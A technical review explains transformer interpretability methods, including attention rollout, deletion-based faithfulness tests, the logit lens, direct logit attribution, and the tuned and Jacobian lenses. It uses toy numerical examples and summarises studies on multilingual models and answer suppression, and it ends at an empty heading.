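Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight models. Rollout applied to only one of the eight, ViT-B/16, because the others have no CLS token that can attend to the whole image. On that model it was the most stable method. When the researchers made small changes to the image, rollout's map had a change score of 0.090, compared with 0.186 for RISE and 1.939 for Grad-CAM.

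Rollout's maps were also nearly flat, scoring 0.126 on a measure of concentration from 0 to 1, compared with 0.692 for AttnLRP. Rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object 64 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for AttnLRP's. A random pixel fell inside the box 61 per cent of the time because the boxes were large and central.

The maps are stable partly because they are flat. A map that gave every patch the same score for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Kurek and colleagues similarly object that an existing mathematical definition of a "faithful" vision transformer seems to emphasise stability alone.

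The two main faithfulness measures provide little information about rollout in particular. The first, faithfulness correlation, hides random groups of pixels and checks whether groups with higher total scores cause larger changes in the output. Rollout's correlation was −0.023, but every method on every model fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and the correlations varied by about 0.23 from image to image. Each group contained 224 features, while the images had 50,176 pixels. Hiding so little of an image probably changed the output too slightly to measure, whichever pixels were hidden.

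On the second measure, which hides pixels in order of their scores, rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, at −0.120, compared with −0.025 for AttnLRP and 0.089 for RISE. This is weak evidence against rollout, because Grad-CAM's score on the same measure was 0.229 on one model and −0.093 on another.

Rollout maps showed sharp, useful spots on the wafers but almost nothing on the ImageNet photographs. Depth can't explain the difference, because both transformers have 12 layers. But ViT-Tiny, used on the wafers, has three heads per layer, while ViT-B/16, used on the photographs, has 12. Averaging more heads may blur the map, especially if only a few of them attend to the object. The wafer images may also be easier, because a defect is a compact pattern on a plain background. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause is unknown.

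Some disagreement between methods and tests is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A deletion test also makes such an assumption, through the values it substitutes for the deleted inputs.

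### When the fill hides the differences

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested the effect of the fill using breast MRI scans. Their model classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed image patches in four ways. Two filled the patches with values far darker or far brighter than anything in the scans, and a third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, uses no fill and removes a patch from the computation by stopping the model from attending to it.

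With the very dark fill, a random order had a deletion score of 0.355 and the six class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test could not separate good maps from random ones. All these scores are close to one third, the average probability for a model guessing among three classes. A few black patches were probably enough to disrupt the model's predictions, wherever they were. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of rollout both scored 0.336. A researcher who had tried only the dark fill could easily have concluded that all the explanations were worthless.

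Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled of the four. It avoids strange pixel values, but a model that has always had every patch available may still behave unusually when some are missing. It also works only for models with attention, so it can't be used to compare them with convolutional networks like those in the wafer study.

With attention masking, ordinary rollout scored 0.413 and last-layer attention scored 0.407, so combining the layers did not help on these scans, unlike on the wafers. The gradient-weighted version did much better, at 0.336, but it had an advantage in this test. The test tracks the probability of a particular class, and only the gradient-weighted map depends on the class.

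To see how much this mattered, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-weighted maps over all three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. The score rose to 0.409, practically the same as ordinary rollout. On this task, almost all the benefit of adding gradients came from knowing which class to explain. The model was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for stronger models.

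## The logit lens: how it is computed and what it has shown

Attention rollout estimates which input tokens the information at a position came from. The logit lens shows what the model would predict from that information if it stopped at a given layer. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, written as a column. The lens computes

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

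This is the formula the model uses to compute its output, including the final normalisation, but applied to an intermediate state instead of the final one. The lens needs no training. The researcher runs the prompt once, saves the residual stream after every layer and applies the formula to each saved state.

This example uses a model whose stream has two numbers and whose vocabulary has three tokens, and it leaves out the normalisation for now. The unembedding gives "France" the vector (1, 0), "Paris" (0, 1) and "the" (−1, 0). A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the stream. If the stream is (2, 1) after some layer, the logits are 2, 1 and −2, and the lens gives "France" a probability of 0.72 and "Paris" 0.27. The next layer adds (0, 3), so the stream becomes (2, 4), the logits become 2, 4 and −2, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.88.

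Researchers usually report one of three things for each layer. The simplest is the top token, which changes here from "France" to "Paris". The second is the rank of the model's final answer, which goes from 2 to 1. With a real vocabulary, rank is more informative than the top token because it can show an answer climbing from 30,000th place to fifth. The third is the KL divergence of the layer's distribution from the final prediction, which is 0.83 after the first of the two layers and 0 after the second.

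### Which normalisation and which position

Llama and Qwen models divide the stream by its root mean square and then multiply each coordinate by a trained scale. The division alone turns (2, 1) into (1.26, 0.63), which lowers the probability of "France" from 0.72 to 0.62 but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. The trained scale can change the ranking. If it halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, "Paris" ranks first, with a probability of 0.59.

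Studies differ in how they normalise the stream. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which introduced the lens, normalises it but leaves out the trained scale. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) and *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, apply the complete final normalisation. The formula in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) multiplies the unnormalised stream by the unembedding. Probabilities from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

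With the complete normalisation, the lens at the last layer must reproduce the model's output. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, checked this for every prompt. The check catches errors such as normalising the last state twice, which is easy to do because some libraries return that state already normalised.

The lens can be applied at any position, but each position predicts the next token. In "The capital of France is", the stream at "is" predicts the answer, so that is the position to examine. The stream at "France" predicts the word after "France", so the absence of "Paris" from the top tokens there is little evidence of whether the model has already connected the country with its capital. Answers that span several tokens are also harder to track, and Rana follows only their first token.

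Logit lens results are often shown as a grid of layers and positions. Each cell contains the top token and is coloured by its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 13 philosophy graduate students try the lens before building a tool for non-experts. The students found interesting cases in their own prompts but struggled to turn them into general findings. One said the method gives "only a partial view".

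### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The first experiments used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in early layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple predictions, such as a word of the right part of speech. The predictions improved with depth and often settled on the model's final output well before the last layer, though that output could be wrong. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "175", the lens first gave "million" and the model finally predicted a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

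GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so applying the lens to the embedding returns the input token. In the layers that followed, the input tokens disappeared from the lens's top predictions almost immediately. Judging by KL divergence, the lens's distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input after a single layer. Nostalgebraist initially concluded that the model does not retain its inputs.

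According to an addendum to the post, the first jump looked larger than it was because it was measured by KL divergence from the final prediction. This divergence becomes very large when a layer gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely in the final prediction. The embedding does this because nearly all of its probability is on the input token. If the final answer is certain and a layer gives it a probability of $10^{-13}$, the divergence is about 30 nats, the highest value on the post's colour scale. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input instead. Input tokens also often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, much better than the rank of about 25,000 expected by chance.

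The most puzzling example was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last few layers. At the first occurrence of "plasma", the input token kept an unusually good rank through the network, perhaps because early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT", the first pieces of "GPT" in the other passage, were not well preserved, so a simple rule about rare words seems unlikely. Late attention heads may well have copied "plasma" from the earlier position. Because the lens is applied to one position at a time, it would not show the word at the later position until they had copied it.

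These observations come from a few passages and involve no intervention. One could test the copying explanation by replacing the state at the first "plasma" with the state of another rare word and checking whether the model repeats that word instead.

### Why intermediate states are readable

Residual connections make it likely that the final unembedding will give meaningful results on earlier layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction that represents "Paris" in one layer tends to mean much the same in the next. If each layer instead rotated the stream into a new set of directions, the stream could keep all its information, but the lens would return nonsense.

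The second proposed reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the model's weights. One change of size 3 adds 9 to the penalty, while three changes of size 1 add only 3, so training favours many small steps over one large one. The two reasons would explain a gradual approach to the final answer, but not why the input token loses its high rank so suddenly. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that resemble the input to late layers that resemble the output, and didn't test either reason in the post. The lens also works poorly on some other models, for which researchers have trained or derived corrections.

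The post cautions that the lens shows only some of what is in the stream. If the toy model had a third coordinate that no token's vector uses, and the stream were (2, 1, 7), the logits would still be 2, 1 and −2, although a later layer could depend on the 7. With normalisation, the 7 would lower the probability of "France" from 0.62 to 0.46, because it makes the vector longer and so shrinks the other two coordinates. A flat distribution can therefore result from a lot of information in the stream that the lens can't read, rather than from uncertainty in the model's prediction.

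Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated that the lens's top token can differ from the information later layers use. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third after layer 20. They copied the hidden state from that position and layer into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the lens had ranked "France" higher.

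### Reading single components with direct logit attribution

Because the stream is a sum, the lens can also be applied to each of its parts. This is called direct logit attribution, and later papers credit it to Elhage and colleagues. In the toy example without normalisation, the state (2, 1) contributes 2, 1 and −2 to the three logits, and the next layer's output (0, 3) contributes 0, 3 and 0. These add up to the final logits of 2, 4 and −2, so the layer only raised the logit for "Paris", by 3.

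Normalisation complicates the sum, because it divides by the size of the whole stream, which depends on every component. The usual solution is to treat that size as a constant, fixed at its value in the actual run. For a component with output $o$, the contribution to the logit of token $t$ is then

$$c_t(o) = W_U[t] \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot o}{\text{rms}(h_L)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the trained scale, $h_L$ is the final stream and $W_U[t]$ is the token's row of the unembedding. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does the same for layer normalisation, using the standard deviation from the run.

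With the size fixed, the contributions add up again, but they no longer equal the effect of removing a component. The final stream (2, 4) has a root mean square of 3.16. If $\gamma$ is 1, the earlier state contributes 0.316 to the logit of "Paris" and the last layer contributes 0.949, for a total of 1.265. Removing the last layer would leave a stream of (2, 1), with a root mean square of 1.58 and a "Paris" logit of 0.632, twice the 0.316 attributed to the earlier state.

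The output of an attention head has to pass through the matrix $W_O$ before it can be compared with the unembedding. Katz and Belinkov tested this on 100 factual prompts that GPT-2-medium answered correctly, measuring how many of the top 50 tokens a head shared with the model's output. They found no relationship without $W_O$, but when they applied it, the overlap grew with depth until it dropped in the last layers.

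In one of Katz and Belinkov's examples, GPT-2 completes "The capital of Japan is the city of". A single attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1 per cent to 25 per cent. The two heads with the longest output vectors were labelled "Yamato" (an old name for Japan) and "cities", and they suggest that the combination produced "Tokyo". The rise in probability was measured directly, but this explanation of it is only plausible, since it depends on what the labels suggest to a reader.

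A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be divided further. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does this for groups of input tokens. The contribution of position $j$ comes from the weighted vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose length Kobayashi and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the attention weight. Projecting this vector onto a token's row of the unembedding shows whether the position raises or lowers that token's logit, which the length alone does not show. Suppose a head gives "France" a weight of 0.55 and the transformed vector for "France" is (0, 2). Before normalisation, "France" then adds 1.1 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to the logit of "the".

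All of these figures cover only the direct path from a component to the output. If a head adds $a$ to the stream, later layers also respond to $a$, and their response affects the logits too. In a note on the method, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a),$$

where $R$ stands for everything the later layers compute. Direct logit attribution measures the first term and ignores the second. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this hurts early heads most. A later head may amplify or cancel their output, and a feed-forward layer may turn it into the answer only afterwards.

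Janiak et al., in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such cancellation in a four-layer transformer, where some heads consistently remove what earlier heads have added. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and a later head subtracts 3 in response. The attribution makes both heads look important, but removing the first would also remove the second's response, leaving the logit unchanged.

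For this reason, some studies follow an attribution with an ablation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that fills in a grid of digits in which no digit may repeat within a column. Attribution showed that a head lowered the logits of digits already in its column. The study then replaced the outputs of such heads with their averages and measured how the logits of illegal moves changed.

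### English in the middle layers

The best-known finding from the logit lens is that models trained mostly on English seem to use English as an intermediate step when they write other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training data is 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One task was to translate single words, such as French "fleur", into Chinese. The 139 Chinese words chosen were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so that the lens could give a probability for the word in each language.

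In the 70-billion-parameter model, translation into Chinese had three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the lens's distribution was almost uniform, with an entropy of 14 bits out of a possible 15. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits and the English word ("flower") was more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became the more probable of the two. The pattern was similar in the smaller models and in a task where the model filled a gap in a sentence.

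Wendler and colleagues don't think Llama-2 translates into English and then into Chinese. They measured how closely the stream aligned with the token vectors overall, relative to how closely those vectors align with each other. The figure stayed near 20 per cent through the English phase and rose to 30 per cent only at the end. Most of the stream in the middle layers therefore points in directions that barely affect the logits. The researchers propose that the model works with concepts that are not words in any language but lie closer to English words because of the training data. The lens can only output tokens, so it would display such a concept as an English word.

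Tokenisation may also contribute. Only 13 per cent of the Russian words in the study were single tokens, compared with 43 per cent of the German and 55 per cent of the French. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as fast as that of its English equivalent, while in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. The detour through English seems less pronounced where the model has a whole token for the target word. Wendler and colleagues did not intervene on the model, so their results can't show whether it relies on the English-like states.

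In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models make their main decisions in an English-centred space. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41 per cent of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the", at least in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B.

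Schut and colleagues also experimented with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction, such as the difference between the states for "love" and "hate", that researchers add to the residual stream to push the output towards a topic. When the model was writing in another language, vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a language-neutral space, all the vectors would work about equally well. The result rules out a perfectly neutral space, but it would also be expected if concepts only lay closer to English than to other languages. English vectors might also work better because the model has seen more English and represents its topics with less noise.

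*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports a more informative experiment. It used sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. With activation patching, Qian and Scherrer copied the residual stream at the last position from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a good translation of a different sentence.

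When the good run was translating into English, patching Gemma-3-4B before layer 15 did almost nothing. Patching at layer 15 raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. A state from an unrelated sentence had the same effect, so it must have carried "write in English" and not the content. Content followed at layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, patching the matching state raised accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while a mismatched state stayed at chance. The choice between closely related languages came much later, and in all three models the order was the same:

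| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the first two steps overlapped because the switch to English built up over several layers. The late stage is less certain than the others because patching rarely switched the output between closely related languages. For Ukrainian and Russian, at most 8 per cent of outputs switched.

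Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default towards English, and their own logit-lens readings agree with the order of the stages. The intervention establishes that the stream carries language and content separately, and that English takes effect earlier than other target languages. It gives weaker support to the idea of a detour through English, because the runs that supplied the English signal were translating into English. Removing the English direction from the middle layers of a French-to-Chinese run would test the detour by showing whether the model became worse at predicting the Chinese word.

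Other interventions show that directions for languages affect the output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which covers seven models and about 1.32 million generated texts, steering along such directions reliably changed the output language. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it. The layers where steering worked varied between models and languages, so layer numbers from one model may not apply to another.

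### Romanised text before the native script

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) noticed a further step in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, the lens showed fragments of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, in layers 20 to 29, before the Hindi script appeared.

To measure this, they counted how often a romanised piece of the target word had a probability above 0.1 in each of a model's last ten layers. In Gemma-2-9B-IT they found such pieces for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. Romanised pieces appeared in at most about 1 per cent of cases when the model was producing a word's first token, but in up to about 20 per cent for the last token in most languages.

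Some matches may be accidental. For tokens in the middle of a word, any part of the romanised spelling counted as a match, and short pieces like "j" or "aza" can also belong to other words. The threshold of 0.1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Saji and colleagues conclude that romanisation serves as a bridge between concepts and the native script. They used activation patching to compare how the model represents a word's meaning in the two scripts. They took the state of a word to be translated, written in Hindi script or in Latin letters, and inserted it into another translation prompt. The effects on the output were nearly identical, with a KL divergence below 0.01. This is good evidence that the representations are similar, but it doesn't show that the romanised pieces seen in late layers help to produce the native word. They could be a by-product, for example if the tokens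 for "darwaza" in the two scripts have similar vectors. An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the romanised token's direction from those layers and checking whether the Hindi word becomes less likely.

### Answers that late layers overrule

The logit lens can also suggest that a model represented the right answer at an intermediate layer but did not output it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

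Yet probes could recover the count from the residual stream at the end of the word with more than 80 per cent accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was always below 80 per cent, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

Datta and colleagues then applied the lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its feed-forward network. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network. They conclude that late layers suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

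The gap can grow without suppression. If the probability of "1" rises from 0.30 to 0.60 while that of the correct "2" rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30 even though the correct answer has also become more probable. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap must be positive at the end. A plot of the correct answer's own probability would be better evidence, as would the answer's rank in the layers before the supposed suppression.

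The intervention partly supports the account. When Datta and colleagues patched in states from a prompt with the correct count, one head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely, by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. But they patched only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the original prompt, whereas the lens analysis used only failures. The patching thus shows that this head can make a correct count less likely, but not that it caused the errors. A more direct test would be to ablate the last feed-forward network's output on the failed prompts and count how many answers become correct.

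In Rana's study of forbidden words, the reading and the intervention match more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 short prompts with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana compared cases where the model obeyed with cases where it used the word anyway. The most useful comparison is limited to prompts where the model was very likely to use the word without the instruction.

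The share of attention on the forbidden word hardly differed between failures (1.1 per cent) and successes (1.2 per cent). In the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27), and the two groups separated after that. With the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 in successes and fell to 0.22 by the end, while in failures it kept rising and reached 0.86. According to direct logit attribution, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, and attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

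Rana then copied states from the run without the instruction into the run with it. In early layers this had no effect. In layers 20 to 27 it raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures, where the instruction had sometimes made the word more likely. Replacing the whole stream at the last layer restores the original answer by definition, so the informative result is where the effect begins, which agrees with the lens. The patching doesn't test the division between attention and feed-forward layers, because it replaced the whole stream. Only the attribution supports that division, although its figure for the last feed-forward network is more reliable than most, since no later layer can cancel what that network adds.

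## Where the logit lens misleads and how the tuned and Jacobian lenses correct it

The logit lens applies the final unembedding to every layer, so it assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing throughout the model. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, only the last layers have to produce vectors that the unembedding can decode. An earlier layer can store "Paris" in any direction that later layers can use.

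The toy model from the previous section shows how the logit lens can mislead. Its token vectors are (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (−1, 0) for "the", so the stream (2, 1) gives the answer "France" with a probability of 0.72. Suppose one layer rotates this stream by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2), and the next layer rotates it back by adding (3, −1). The model's output doesn't change. But between the two layers, the logits for "France", "Paris" and "the" are −1, 2 and 1 respectively, so the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.71 and "France" only 0.04.

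This misreading would be hard to notice, because "Paris" is a sensible word to find in a prompt about France. A researcher might conclude that "Paris" was a candidate output that later layers suppressed.

### Signs of drift in real models

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) use the term representational drift for features that take different forms in different layers. They looked for it by comparing the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different depths. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies across many texts and which coordinates vary together. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 4 in another, the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 8/17, or 0.47.

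In Pythia 12B, a language model built for research, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. This was visible only after Belrose and colleagues removed two coordinates with extremely high variance. Such coordinates can hide any amount of drift. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 1,000 to both matrices in the example raises their similarity from 0.47 to 0.99999. The researchers also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which the unembedding is designed for.

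The logit lens has a second weakness, which has nothing to do with rotation. The final stream is the current stream plus everything that the remaining layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} F_m(h_{m-1}).$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. If those layers add about (0, 3) whatever the text, the unembedding always receives streams that include this constant when the model runs normally, and applying it to a stream without the constant may produce nonsense.

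The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even though they used a modified lens that runs the model's last layer before the unembedding. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

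The lens can also favour certain words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives the words the model predicts about a sixteenth of the probability that the final predictions give them, on a geometric average. The divergence between the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and a much larger one was only 0.0068 bits.

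Because of this bias, a word's probability can rise from layer to layer either because the model's computation increasingly supports the word or because a bias against it is fading. Belrose and colleagues argue that the sequence of readings can't represent a rational agent's changing beliefs, since nobody should be able to predict which way such beliefs will move.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both weaknesses with a trained map for each layer. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds a vector $b_\ell$ and then applies the ordinary logit lens:

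$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix can undo a rotation, and the vector can supply the constant that later layers usually add. Mathematicians call such a combination an affine map. The model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p_L \parallel p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\big],$$

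where $p_L$ is the model's final prediction and the average runs over many positions in many texts.

In the rotation example, the logit lens's reading has a KL divergence of 1.88 nats from the final prediction. With enough varied examples, training would reduce this to zero by finding

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 0),$$

which turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1). For a stream of 768 numbers, the matrix has about 590,000 entries. A separate unembedding for each layer would need over 38 million with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and Belrose and colleagues found that these took longer to train and often predicted worse. They could train a full set of tuned lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

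The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and much lower perplexity in every model family tested, including BLOOM. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest drop in performance. Maps trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, so the chat training had evidently changed the form of the internal states very little.

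The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training also take more layers to settle. For each example, they recorded the training step and the layer after which the top answer stopped changing. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between step and layer was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that examples learned later in this task tended to settle in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the 11 tasks.

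Belrose et al. (2023) tested whether the tuned lens uses the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each one from the model's residual stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along ten important directions with values from other texts and compared the changes in the lens's output with the changes in the model's. The changes matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

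These tests rule out a lens that relies on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the displayed word is already present at that layer.

### Can a trained map run ahead of the model?

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own final predictions, partly so that training would not reward it for predicting better than the model. But those predictions depend on everything the later layers compute, so the lens can still learn to give the answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

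Suppose the next layer of the toy model adds (0, 3) when the first coordinate of the stream is greater than 1, and nothing otherwise. The layer turns (2, 1) into (2, 4), which predicts "Paris" with probability 0.88, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. If these are the only two states in the training data, a tuned lens can match the final predictions exactly by adding 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second. For (2, 1), it then shows "Paris" before the layer that produces "Paris" has run, while the logit lens correctly shows "France".

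*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required the model to work out that a planet is Mars and then give its colour. In the upper layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

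In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. The constant is the same for every input, so the better predictions in those layers aren't evidence of what the model has computed from a particular prompt. It probably improves predictions by raising the probability of words that are common in any text.

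This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know when the model arrived at its final prediction, but not to someone who only wants to estimate that prediction from an early layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026. It also uses one matrix per layer, but the matrix comes from derivatives instead of training. If a small change in the stream at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ shifts the final stream at position $t'$, the Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ records by how much, for every pair of coordinates. The J-lens averages these matrices:

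$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \geq t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. Each position is a source, with itself and every later position as targets, giving 8,256 pairs per prompt. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the lens with a sum over target positions instead of an average. For prompts of equal length, this changes only the scale of $J_\ell$, and the final normalisation removes the difference.

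Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the rotation example, a change in the rotated stream passes through the layer that rotates it back, so $J_\ell$ is the corrective matrix that the tuned lens learns. In the second example, a very small change to (2, 1) doesn't affect whether the layer adds (0, 3), so the derivative is the identity and the J-lens still shows "France".

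| What the next layer does | Stream now | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the stream back | (−1, 2) | Paris | France | France | France |
| Adds (0, 3) if the first coordinate exceeds 1 | (2, 1) | France | Paris | France | Paris |

Layers in a real model are rarely such clean switches, and a derivative does include some of what they compute. If the model is answering a question about capitals, more "France" in the stream may make "Paris" more likely. Averaging over many contexts reduces this effect. For example, a small push towards "France" might raise the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of three prompts, about capitals, languages and travel. It might also raise "Paris" by 0.9, but only in the prompt about capitals, and "French" by 0.9, but only in the prompt about languages. The average gains are then 0.5 for "France" and 0.3 each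 for "Paris" and "French", so "France" comes first even though "Paris" gained more in the first prompt and "French" gained more in the second.

The J-lens has a different purpose from the logit lens because it includes later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" is an unlikely continuation right after "Jordan" but a very likely one four words later. A direction at "Jordan" that makes "basketball" more likely at any later position contributes to the J-lens score for that word. The lens therefore shows what a state tends to make the model output now or later, on average across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call such content verbalizable, meaning that the model could put it into words if the occasion arose.

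In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. None of the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence, but at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". It switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write, only in the last few layers.

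An intervention by Gurnee and colleagues supports the idea that the J-lens finds words the model can output later. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it and asked it to report any thought it detected. While the model processed this request, they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the residual stream. In most trials the model named that word, and only at the point in its answer where the report belonged.

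### How the three lenses compare

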